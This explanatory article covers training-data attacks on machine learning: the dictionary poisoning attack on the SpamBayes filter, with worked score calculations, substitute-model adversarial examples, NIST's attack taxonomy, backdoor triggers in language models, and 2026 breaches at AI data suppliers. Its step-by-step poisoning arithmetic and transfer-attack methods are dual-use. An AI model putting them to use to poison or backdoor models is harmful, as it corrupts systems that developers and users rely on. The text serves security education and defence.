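# Data-access attacks on training data: the dictionary attack, data injection and the defences

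## How a model can be attacked through its training data

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To make a spam filter, for instance, a developer can collect thousands of emails, mark which ones are junk, and run an algorithm that works out a rule from them, instead of writing the rules by hand. The result is a model, and the examples are its training data. The language models behind chatbots are also made this way, using a large part of the public web as training data.

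A model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can add their own examples may be able to change that behaviour. Security researchers call this poisoning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first cases to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against an email spam filter. "Data-access attack" is a looser name for any attack that works through access to training data, whether the attacker reads the data or writes to it.

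### A spam filter that learns

The filter in the 2008 case was SpamBayes, a free program that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by then. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, chose it partly because it relied on machine learning alone, while some other filters used a learned score as one of several factors.

Each training example for SpamBayes is an email labelled "spam" if it is junk or "ham" if it is legitimate. The program splits the email into tokens, here mostly single words, and records which ones occur. These are the example's features, the measurable properties that the algorithm works with. The program ignores everything else about the message, including word order.

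Training then consists of counting. For each word *w* the filter computes a raw score:

P(w) = (share of spam containing w) ÷ (share of spam containing w + share of ham containing w)

A word that occurs in 1% of the spam and 9% of the ham gets 0.1. The trouble is that a word with only one or two appearances would get an extreme score on almost no evidence, so SpamBayes blends the raw score with a prior guess *x*:

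f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) ÷ (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and *s* sets the weight of the prior guess. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word that has appeared once, in a spam message, scores 0.75, while a word that has appeared in 99 spam messages and no ham scores 0.995. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper with the same title as the NIST catalogue, describes the result as a smoothed estimate of the probability that an email containing the word is spam.

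When a new message arrives, the filter combines the scores of the message's most informative words into a single score using Fisher's method, a standard statistical technique. It labels the message spam if this score is above an upper threshold, ham if it is below a lower one, and "unsure" if it is in between.

A false positive is legitimate mail that such a filter marks as spam, and a false negative is spam that it lets through. Nelson and colleagues consider legitimate mail in the "unsure" pile nearly as bad as a false positive, because a user who has to search that pile for real mail saves little time by having a filter.

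Counting words is only one way to learn, but many other methods share the feature that matters for security. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the general procedure as a search for the classifier *f* that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here each training example has features *x* and a label *y*, the loss ℓ measures how badly f does on that example, ρ is a penalty on complicated classifiers, and λ sets its weight. Every example contributes a term to the sum, regardless of who wrote it or why.

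The procedure also assumes that future data will resemble the training data, a property statisticians call stationarity. Email breaks this assumption all the time, because spammers change their pitches and people write about new things. The usual remedy is to retrain the filter. Nelson and colleagues consider an organisation that does this periodically, say weekly, on all the mail its members receive. This keeps the filter current, but it also lets a stranger add to next week's training set by sending an email.

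Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can get some of their own examples into the training set, which they call the contamination assumption. This is a fairly mild assumption for email. If the organisation retrains on everything, the attacker's messages are included automatically. If somebody labels the training mail by hand, they are still included, correctly labelled as spam. An organisation that retrains only on the filter's mistakes is harder to reach, though an attacker might be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. The attacker does not choose the label in any of these cases.

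### How developers make a language model

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a unit from a fixed vocabulary that is often a whole word or part of one. A chatbot produces an answer by choosing one token after another. Developers measure training data in tokens, and the numbers are very large.

Developers start by collecting web pages. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, and many developers use Common Crawl, a public repository of these pages. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the text in Common Crawl from before 2023 alone comes to 240 trillion tokens. Some companies also run their own crawlers.

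Most of that raw material never reaches a model. The technical report *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a typical filtering process. The developers first extracted the main text of each page and discarded menus and boilerplate. They blocked web addresses known to be malicious, kept only pages that a classifier confidently identified as English or Chinese, and used a model to detect prohibited content. Then they removed near-duplicates and used two more models, trained for the purpose, to filter the remaining pages for quality. They trained the finished model on 20.7 trillion tokens in total. These steps remove a lot of poor-quality text, but they are not designed to detect a fluent, original page that someone wrote to influence a model.

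In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Nobody labels the data, since the correct answer at each point is the token that comes next in the document. This gives an attacker more control than email does, because whoever writes a web page supplies both the input and the "label".

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern language model released with the data and code for every stage of its training, so readers can see how much data each stage used. The group, led from the Allen Institute for AI, assembled a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion. The second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, including some worked instructions. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, trained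 it to handle long documents.

A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, and for Olmo 3 this took several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. In preference learning, it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts towards the better kind. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, for instance when a program verifies its answer to a mathematics problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe an older, widely copied method in which people compare answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and developers choose that data more carefully.

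Text by outsiders enters at nearly every one of these stages, and the web is the most open route. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that an outsider can reach pretraining just by placing content online, whereas an attack on post-training needs access to a later part of the pipeline. That access is not always hard to get, because organisations commonly gather fine-tuning examples from crowd workers or open-source communities. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these contributions are difficult to vet, so malicious ones can get in.

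Commercial developers disclose less about their training data than the Olmo team does, but European Union law now requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, gives a fair idea of how many parties handle the data. It lists Common Crawl, datasets from the hosting platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed collections, private datasets from other third parties, pages from the company's own crawler, AI-generated text, and physical texts the company acquired. It also lists chats and coding sessions from users who send feedback or allow training on their data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, released in two configurations as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, adds crowd workers, whose tasks include selecting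 the answers they prefer. OpenAI has a similar summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's summary describes the crawled sites by type, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, and puts the amount of text at "more than 10 trillion" tokens, the highest option on the form. A reader can learn from it which routes into the training data exist, but not which pages were collected through them.

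### Three axes for sorting attacks

Poisoning is one of several ways to attack a learning system, and the names for these attacks overlap heavily. Barreno and colleagues proposed a three-axis classification that later work still uses.

The influence axis describes what the attacker can manipulate. In a causative attack, the attacker controls some of the training data and so influences what the model learns. In an exploratory attack, the model is already fixed, and the attacker looks for inputs that it handles badly, perhaps by sending test messages and observing the results. For example, a spammer makes an exploratory attack by replacing a suspicious word with a rarer synonym, and a causative attack by sending mail this month to change next month's filter. Huang and colleagues observed that known attacks by real spammers on deployed filters tended to be exploratory and aimed at getting spam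 into the inbox.

The security violation is the kind of harm an attack causes. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, which for a spam filter means false negatives. An availability attack stops the system from doing its normal work, usually through false positives. The dictionary attack, for example, makes a filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner may switch it off. Huang and colleagues later added a third kind, privacy, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information in its training data. An attacker could, for example, use a spam filter's classifications to work out which names appear in a company's private mail. Language models need a broader definition of an integrity violation, which Vassilev and colleagues define as forcing the system to produce output that serves the attacker's objective.

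An attack's specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. A contractor who wants the filter to block one rival's bid to a customer is making a targeted attack, while an attacker who wants the filter to fail on ordinary mail in general is making an indiscriminate one. Barreno and colleagues treat every axis as a spectrum, especially this one.

Leaving privacy aside, the axes give eight combinations, and Barreno and colleagues have a spam example for each.

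| Attack | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Train it to pass any one of many versions of a planned message |
| Causative, availability | Train the filter to block one expected legitimate message | Train it to block a large part of all legitimate mail |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message until it gets through | Try many spam messages and use whichever gets through |
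| Exploratory, availability | Forge one person's address on a spam run, so that bounces and angry replies bury their inbox | Do the same to many people, such as the staff of an organisation |

In a causative integrity attack, the spammer rearranges the words of a coming sales pitch into a harmless message before launching the campaign. A filter that looks at single words cannot tell the two apart. If the harmless version enters the training set as ham, the filter learns to treat those words as harmless, and the real pitch is more likely to get through. The attack only works if the filter retrains on the harmless messages before the campaign starts. It is also hard to shift the scores of words that are already very strong signs of spam.

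### Poisoning, backdoors and amounts of poison

Poisoning, which belongs to the causative half of that table, means changing a model's behaviour by changing its training data. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any interference during training. They call poisoning through examples "data poisoning" and reserve "model poisoning" for attacks by someone who controls the model itself, such as a supplier who ships a doctored one. Both differ from prompt injection, which gives a finished model hostile instructions during a task without changing the model. The effects of poisoning are part of the model, so they persist wherever it is used.

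Some poisoning makes a model worse in general, while a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, appears. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that outputs the attacker's chosen label whenever a picture contains a small square of white pixels. In text, the trigger can be a specific token or a sentence, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists writing styles. A useful trigger is rare in normal use, because otherwise the behaviour would appear by accident and somebody would investigate. A model with a well-chosen trigger can therefore score as well as usual on ordinary tests. After poisoning the training data, the attacker also needs the trigger to reach the model, in an input that they write themselves or that somebody else supplies.

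Two common measures of how much poison an attack uses are the poison count, which is the number of injected examples, and the poison rate, which is their share of the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) follows common practice in recording amounts as percentages. However, a percentage needs a unit, such as messages or words. If a training set contains 990 ordinary emails of 200 words each and 10 attack emails of 50,000 words each, the poison rate is 1% by number of emails and about 72% by number of words.

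With language models, the rate can also mislead because a tiny share of the training data can still be a lot of text. In a pretraining run of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, one token in a million is 5.9 million tokens, or nearly 12,000 web pages of 500 tokens each. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the attacker's work grows with the training set, but a larger training set does not by itself protect against an attack that needs a fixed number of pages.

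## Reading training data and writing to it: two kinds of access

Someone who copies a company's training data learns what its model was trained on but doesn't change the model. Someone who sends the company a misleading example may change the next version of the model without seeing the rest of the data. Strictly defined, a "data-access attack" is only the copying, but the term is also used loosely for both.

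That definition comes from *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft report for NIST that lists data access and poisoning as separate attacks on the training phase. In a data-access attack, the attacker obtains some or all of the training data and can use it to train a substitute for the target model. They then test inputs on the substitute and send the promising ones to the target. On the influence axis this is an exploratory attack, because the target has finished training by the time those inputs reach it.

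NIST withdrew the draft by Tabassi and colleagues in March 2023 without finalising it, in favour of a new document that became final in January 2024. Vassilev and colleagues wrote its 2025 edition.

### From stolen data to a working attack

Suppose a spammer steals the labelled emails that trained a company's spam filter. They train their own filter on these emails and write a sales pitch. If their filter blocks the pitch, they keep changing words until a version gets through, then send that version to the company. Experimenting on the real filter would be slower and might draw attention, and the spammer often wouldn't know which messages had arrived.

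A substitute also lets its owner see inside it. This matters most for neural networks, which are models with many layers of simple numerical units. The attacker can compute the network's gradient, meaning how its error would respond to a small change in each part of the input. A standard formula, the fast gradient sign method, turns this into an attack:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ c(F, x, y))

*x* is the original input, *y* its correct label, *F* the substitute and *c* a measure of the substitute's error, and ε sets the size of the change. For an image, the formula makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the error. If the substitute misclassifies the changed input *x\**, then *x\** is an adversarial example, an input with a small deliberate change that makes a model fail.

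An attacker who has all the data and the right program can copy a simple model such as SpamBayes exactly, because the same counts produce the same scores. More often the copy, called a substitute, is approximate because some of the data is missing or the attacker does not know how the target works. The attack then relies on transferability, which Tabassi and colleagues define as the ability of an adversarial example to work on models other than the one used to make it. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes, so an input that crosses the substitute's boundary tends to cross the target's as well. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found that transfer depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

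### A classic experiment and some recent ones

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test on MetaMind, an online service that trained models for its customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the service trained a classifier that was 94.97% accurate. They could submit an image and receive a label, but they could not see the model.

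For the attack itself, the researchers acted as though they had never seen the training data. They started with 150 digit images from outside the training set, used MetaMind's model to label them, and trained a rough substitute on the results. Next they made an altered copy of each image, choosing changes that the substitute's output was sensitive to, and used MetaMind's model to label the copies too. Each round doubled the size of the set. After six rounds, the substitute recognised 81.20% of new digits, far fewer than the target did. But when the researchers used it to alter 10,000 test images, MetaMind's model got 84.24% of them wrong.

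The starting images might have been too similar to the training data, so the researchers repeated the attack with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. The substitute model built from these digits was only 67.00% accurate, yet the target still misclassified 78.72% of the altered images. The alterations were fairly large, since each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people could still read the digits. The same approach worked on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered images. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), those attacks needed only 800 queries.

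The substitute's design mattered more than you would expect from the headline results. Against a digit classifier the researchers had trained themselves, adversarial examples made with nine substitute designs transferred at rates from 43.48% to 75.74%, with a somewhat larger pixel change of 0.4. The best substitute copied the target's design. A gap of that size would matter to an attacker, although Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of design as limited.

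The MetaMind attack was what Tabassi and colleagues call an oracle attack, not strictly a data-access attack, because the attacker got the labels by querying the target. Earlier researchers had trained substitute models on datasets they collected independently, which Papernot and colleagues considered impractical for an attacker who could not gather and label tens of thousands of examples. An attacker who steals the training data gets those examples already collected and labelled. But even if the developer keeps the data secret, an attacker who can query the model may still be able to train a good substitute.

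These results are ten years old and come from small classifiers. More recent work finds that transfer still happens, though unevenly. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes tests on 36 image models that had gone through adversarial training, a defence in which developers add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Adversarial examples made on these models transferred significantly better than those made on ordinary ones. A developer who releases a hardened model may therefore give attackers a better substitute for attacking other developers' models.

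*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that the success of attacks on detectors of faked media also depended strongly on what the substitute and target models had in common. With one attack method, a shared underlying network mattered more, while with another, shared pretraining and training data did. This is some evidence that stolen training data would help an attacker, at least with certain methods. It also means that a failed transfer is weak evidence that a target is secure, because the attacker may have picked an unsuitable substitute. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer works remarkably well, but that nothing guarantees a given attack will succeed.

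Attackers on language models often don't need to steal data or build a substitute model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can search for effective inputs on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and then try those inputs on a closed model. Some of these inputs work on the closed model too.

### How NIST's terms have changed

On the writing side, the 2019 draft divides poisoning into direct and indirect forms. Direct poisoning includes injection, manipulation and logic corruption. In indirect poisoning, attackers who cannot reach the processed data that the model trains on must tamper with the data before it is processed. The 2025 edition reorganises most of this classification.

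| 2019 draft | Meaning | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Obtaining training data, which the attacker can use to build a substitute | No glossary entry; seeing the data is part of "attacker knowledge" |
| Data injection | Adding examples and leaving the existing ones as they are | No glossary entry; "inserting" samples is one form of "training data control" |
| Data manipulation | Changing the inputs or labels of existing examples | No glossary entry; "modifying" samples is another form of training data control, and "label flipping" covers changes to labels |
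| Logic corruption | Tampering with the learning algorithm | No glossary entry; the closest terms are "source code control" and "model poisoning" |
| Indirect poisoning | Tampering with data before the developer processes it | No glossary entry |
| Substitute model | The attacker's approximation of the target | Kept, in the discussion of transferability |

Under the old scheme, an attack could be both direct and indirect. A spammer who mails a spam filter acts before any processing, which makes the attack indirect, but also adds new examples, which makes it an injection and therefore direct. "Direct" and "indirect" describe where in the process the attacker acts, while "injection" and "manipulation" describe what happens to the dataset.

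Vassilev and colleagues avoid this by treating what attackers can do separately from what they know, so an attacker who knows all the training data might still have no way to change it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker falls in between, for example by having data similar to the training data. They also leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, which may be why plain theft of training data no longer appears as a separate attack.

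An attacker who sends email works under a "label limit", which means that the attacker supplies an example but does not control its label. Poisoning under this restriction, including the dictionary attack, is called "clean-label" poisoning.

The older distinction between injection and manipulation is still worth keeping, because adding an example and editing a stored one usually require different access.

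### Does a poisoner need to reach the stored data?

Some poisoning attacks require access to stored training data, but the dictionary attack requires only the ability to send email. eCampusOntario's *Categories of Attacks*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook on secure machine learning, includes the dictionary attack as an example, even though, according to the chapter, a poisoner "must have access to the location of the training data". That requirement does apply to removing stored data, which the chapter counts as one method of poisoning.

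Writing to training data differs from reading it because, under the contamination assumption, an attacker can get examples into the training set without seeing or changing the others, or knowing where the organisation keeps them.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the intake, the route by which new examples reach the training set. A filter that retrains on incoming mail has an open intake, and so does a language model that trains on crawled web pages. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can also submit files to platforms that collect suspicious programs, and that anti-virus tools then label these files for use as training data. A hospital that trains a model once, using only scans from its own machines, has a fairly closed intake. The textbook's rule is roughly right there, because an outsider would probably have to break in to poison the model.

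Someone who comments on a web page is harder to classify. They have no account on any developer's system, but their comment becomes training data if a crawler saves the page and the filters keep it. This is better described as injection than manipulation, because the comment alters an existing page but no stored example. The crawler collects the page with the comment already on it. The commenter can read the page but normally cannot tell whether it became training data.

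A labelling contractor has limited access of both kinds, with the developer's permission. They read the examples in their batch and supply the labels. The spammer, by contrast, chooses the content of a message but not its label. A contractor who deliberately mislabels examples is manipulating data, though only within their batch. If the job includes writing examples, such as prompts and answers for supervised fine-tuning, the contractor can also inject data.

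A thief who copies the entire dataset knows far more than the commenter or the contractor, but has no influence on the model. The thief can build a substitute model and could also use the data to design a more effective injection. They would still need a way to get the injection into the training data, which might be the same public email address that was already open to them.

The textbook's attacker seems to be an insider who can edit the dataset. They can change labels, rewrite inputs and delete examples, but these edits have no effect until somebody trains a model on the edited data. Even an insider may have write access without read access, because an administrator can allow an account to add records to a database but not to read them. An insider who can change the training code may not need to touch the data at all, a case that Tabassi and colleagues call logic corruption.

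### What encryption and access control can stop

Tabassi and colleagues suggest traditional access control measures, such as encryption, to defend against data-access attacks. They suggest different defences against poisoning, namely sanitisation and robust statistics, which limит how far bad examples can distort a model.

Encryption prevents a thief who takes a disk or intercepts a transfer from reading the data without the key. Some forms also reveal whether anyone has altered the data. Access control determines which people and programs may read, add, edit or delete records. It is a good defence against editing in place, because most staff can do their jobs without permission to change a stored dataset. It offers less protection against the few who need that permission. Vassilev and colleagues include access controls, sanitisation and provenance records among the protections against targeted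 poisoning.

Both measures have limits even against theft. An intruder with an employee's password looks like that employee to the system, which will decrypt the data for them. Training programs normally need readable data, so the machines that run them are also targets. Cryptographers have developed ways to keep data protected throughout training, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers may still extract information about the data by querying the finished model. Encrypting the data also doesn't prevent an attacker from using the model's answers to build a substitute model, as in the MetaMind experiment.

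The more basic limit is that neither measure detects bad data that arrives through the normal intake. A company's mail server accepts a spammer's message because it has to accept mail from strangers. The server encrypts the message and stores it with the others, and the next week an authorised program decrypts it and trains the filter on it. Nobody has broken a rule or used a permission they should not have had. Bad data can enter the same way through a crawled web page or a contractor's answer.

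A developer could extend access control to data intake, for example by accepting data only from known suppliers. This would shut out most strangers, but it would also reduce the variety and volume that make web data valuable. The developer would rely more on those suppliers, who can have security problems of their own.

### Thefts and exposures in 2026

Mercor, a startup, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed a security breach, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The company said it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group had planted code in the library to collect passwords and other credentials.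 Developers found and removed the code within hours.

It is much less certain what the intruders took from Mercor. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the group's claims, and reports that customers' datasets had leaked were unconfirmed. Meta nevertheless paused its work with the company, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described the customers' training methods as the most sensitive material at stake.

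TechRepublic uses "poisoned" to describe a LiteLLM update that contained malicious software, not poisoned training data. Nolan doesn't mention any dataset being altered. Even if customers' datasets did leak, a thief could hardly use them to rebuild a large language model, because one supplier's work would be a small part of the trillions of tokens needed to train it. The datasets would probably be more useful to a competitor who wanted to know what another company was teaching its models.

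Fireworks, which provides AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the first, a criminal group stole billing information and credentials. In the second, intruders came in through a cloud provider, reached Fireworks's development machines and ran their own program on them. The hackers gained access to "datasets and other AI-related data", which could include training data. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one customer, the workspace company Notion, told its users that the attackers had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, though these are training data only if someone trains a model on them.

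Greig describes theft and exposure, not alteration. However, an intruder who can run programs on a development machine can often change files there too. After such a breach, a company has reason to check its stored datasets for edits as well as replace the stolen credentials.

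## The dictionary attack on a learning spam filter

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends the owner of a spam filter emails that each contain a huge list of ordinary words. When the filter next retrains, it treats these emails as examples of spam and raises the spam score of nearly every word on the list. Legitimate mail uses the same words, so the filter starts to block it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) developed this attack and tested it on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

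### Three attacks with the same name

"Dictionary attack" usually refers to a way of guessing passwords that doesn't involve machine learning. The attacker tries each entry in a list of words and common passwords until one works.

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, used the name "dictionary attack" for a way of disguising spam. The spammer adds random dictionary words to a sales pitch, hoping that the innocent words will outweigh the suspicious ones. This padding changes the message, not the filter, so it is an exploratory attack. The attack by Nelson and colleagues is causative, and the emails that carry its word list don't need to get past the filter.

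The older usage survives in some later work. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) calls padding with random words a "dictionary attack" and padding with common words a "focused attack", although Nelson and colleagues had already used both terms for attacks on training. "Bayesian poisoning", another common phrase in writing about spam, covers both padding and attacks on training.

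### Padding spam to get past a filter

Wittel and Wu started with a short spam message with two header lines, a line of advertising and a link. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages from public collections, and it easily classified the short message as spam. Then they padded the message with either random dictionary words or words from a list of common English words, making 1,000 versions at each of several lengths.

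| Words added | Random dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

A hundred common words were enough to get most versions classified as legitimate mail. Another filter, CRM114, caught every padded message.

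The result puzzled people on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, expected common words to score mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that SpamBayes ignores. Epler (2004) looked up 100 common English words in a personal SpamBayes database and found that some were strong signs of spam, but few were more than slight signs of ham. Meyer (2004) objected that the test message had almost no headers and that the training mail was a mixture of collections. A filter trained on ham from one source and spam from another can learn to tell the two sources apart, which makes its results hard to interpret.

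Meyer then repeated the test. On a similar mixture of public mail, 781 of 1,000 messages padded with 100 common words passed as ham. On Meyer's own mail, none passed with any amount of padding under any of three ways of training the filter, although in one case the filter marked 903 of 1,000 as "unsure". One person's mail is a small sample, but the result suggests that the success of padding depends heavily on the mail used to train the filter.

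Random words also did badly in other tests. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls adding them to a small spam message and sending the padded copies through POPFile, another learning filter, which let only 0.04% through. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, give a likely reason. Most dictionary words are uncommon, and an uncommon word is more likely to have appeared in earlier spam than in ham, partly because spammers have been adding random words.

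### From padding to poisoning

Pitt (2004) pointed out in the SpamBayes discussion that once enough spammers padded their messages with common words, a filter retrained on those messages would quickly come to treat the words as neutral or even as signs of spam. That would defeat the padding, but it could also hurt the filter's owner, whose legitimate mail contains the same words. Wittel and Wu asked for research on this effect, especially on how retraining affects false positives.

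The same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that they used to train and test a filter. Graham-Cumming reports that the filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. So padding spam with common words can poison a filter even if the spammer only wants to get past it.

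A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes a deliberate version. A big spammer who wanted filters to block a particular word could add it to the padding in their messages. Users would mark the messages as spam, and their filters would then count the word against any legitimate message that contained it. The post notes that this would work less well on words that already appeared often in a user's legitimate mail, but it might work on a word that was about to become common, such as the name of a person in the news.

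Nelson and colleagues extended this from one word to the whole vocabulary of a language. They assumed that the attacker can write the body of each email but not its headers, and that the victim always trains on the attack emails as spam.

### What 101 emails do to a word's score

Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and an attacker adds 101 emails that all contain the same word list. That is 1% of the new total. A word that appears in 10 ham messages and no spam starts with a raw score of 0. After the attack its raw score is

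P(w) = (101 ÷ 5,101) ÷ (101 ÷ 5,101 + 10 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.0198 ÷ 0.0218 ≈ 0.91

SpamBayes then smooths the score by blending in a neutral 0.5, which by default has the weight of a single email. The word now appears in 111 messages, so its final score is

f(w) = (0.5 + 111 × 0.908) ÷ (1 + 111) ≈ 0.90

The same calculation for a common word, and for a word that the filter has never seen, gives quite different results.

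| Word's earlier appearances | Raw score before → after | Smoothed score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ham, 0 spam | 0 → 0.91 | 0.05 → 0.90 |
| 500 ham, 50 spam | 0.09 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.23 |
| None | undefined → 1 | 0.5 → 0.995 |

The attack raises the share of spam containing each listed word by about 2 percentage points. That increase is ten times the share of ham containing the rare word (0.2%), but only a fifth of the share containing the common word (10%). Eleven attack emails would be enough to push the rare word's score above 0.5, while the common word would need more than 500.

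Rare words therefore cause most of the damage. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a trade-off for the attacker, because the words whose spam scores are easiest to shift are also the least likely to appear in a given message. But ordinary mail is full of individually rare words, such as surnames, product names and job-specific jargon, and a long enough list will contain some of them.

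Words that are not on the list become slightly less suspicious, because the attack adds spam messages that don't contain them. A word that appears in 50 spam and 50 ham messages falls from a raw score of 0.5 to 0.495 if the attacker leaves it out. This drop is much too small to offset the increases for words on the list.

### From word scores to a verdict

To classify a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the *n* chosen scores by Fisher's method:

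S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f(w))

H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) ÷ 2

Here χ²₂ₙ(t) is the probability that a chi-square variable with 2n degrees of freedom is no larger than t. S is close to 1 when the word scores are high, and H is close to 1 when they are low. The message score *I* runs from 0 for clear ham to 1 for clear spam. By default, the lower threshold is 0.15 and the upper one is 0.9.

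With one word, I equals that word's score. When several words agree, the message score is more extreme than any single word's score. For example, two words that each score 0.9 give 0.96.

Suppose a short legitimate email has five informative words, three like the rare word in the table and two like the common one. Before the attack it scores about 0.001, so it is clearly ham. After the attack it scores about 0.82 and goes to the "unsure" pile. If four of the five words are rare, the score after the attack is 0.96 and the filter marks the email as spam. In both cases the common words still count as evidence of ham, but not enough to keep the email classified as ham.

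### The argument for including every word

Nelson and colleagues did not choose a dictionary just because it was convenient. They derived it from a statement of what the attacker wants, which is to find the set of words *a* that maximises

E[I_a(m)], with m drawn from p

The next legitimate message is *m*, and *p* represents the attacker's knowledge of it as a probability for each word. I_a(m) is the message's score after the filter trains on an attack email containing the words in *a*.

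SpamBayes scores each word using only the total numbers of spam and ham messages and how many of each contain that word. Once the attacker has decided how many emails to send, adding "invoice" to them doesn't change the score of "meeting". The attacker can therefore consider each word separately.

Adding a word to the attack email also normally raises that word's score. A higher word score never lowers the message score, because it can only increase S and reduce H. Adding a word can therefore help the attacker but not hurt them. If the attacker has no idea what the next message will say, the best attack email contains every possible word.

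Nobody can write an email containing every possible token, because the tokens include every name, misspelling and web address. An attacker can approximate it by using all the words in a dictionary of the victim's language. An attacker who knows which words a particular target message will contain needs only those words. This is called the focused attack, and its emails are much shorter.

### Where the argument fails

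The argument does not quite hold even for SpamBayes, as Nelson shows in an appendix to the thesis. One exception arises because the filter ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a message with two informative words that score 0.02 and 0.3 has a message score of about 0.046. If the attack raises the second word's score to 0.5, the filter ignores that word and the message score falls to 0.02, so the message looks more legitimate even though one of its words looks more like spam. This cannot happen in a message with more than 150 words outside the ignored range, because another word then replaces the ignored one.

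The other exception arises when spam greatly outnumbers ham. SpamBayes compares the share of spam containing a word with the share of ham containing it, as if spam and ham were equally common, and adding a word to the attack email can then lower the word's score. For example, a word that has appeared in one ham message and no spam has a smoothed score of 0.25, because with so little evidence the neutral 0.5 still has a lot of weight. An extra appearance in spam is evidence that the word indicates spam, but it also reduces the weight of the neutral value. If there is more than seven times as much spam as ham, the reduction in weight has the larger effect. That threshold is for a single attack email, and it rises quickly as more are sent. By Nelson's formula, an attack of 101 emails would have this problem only if spam outnumbered ham by more than 307 to 1.

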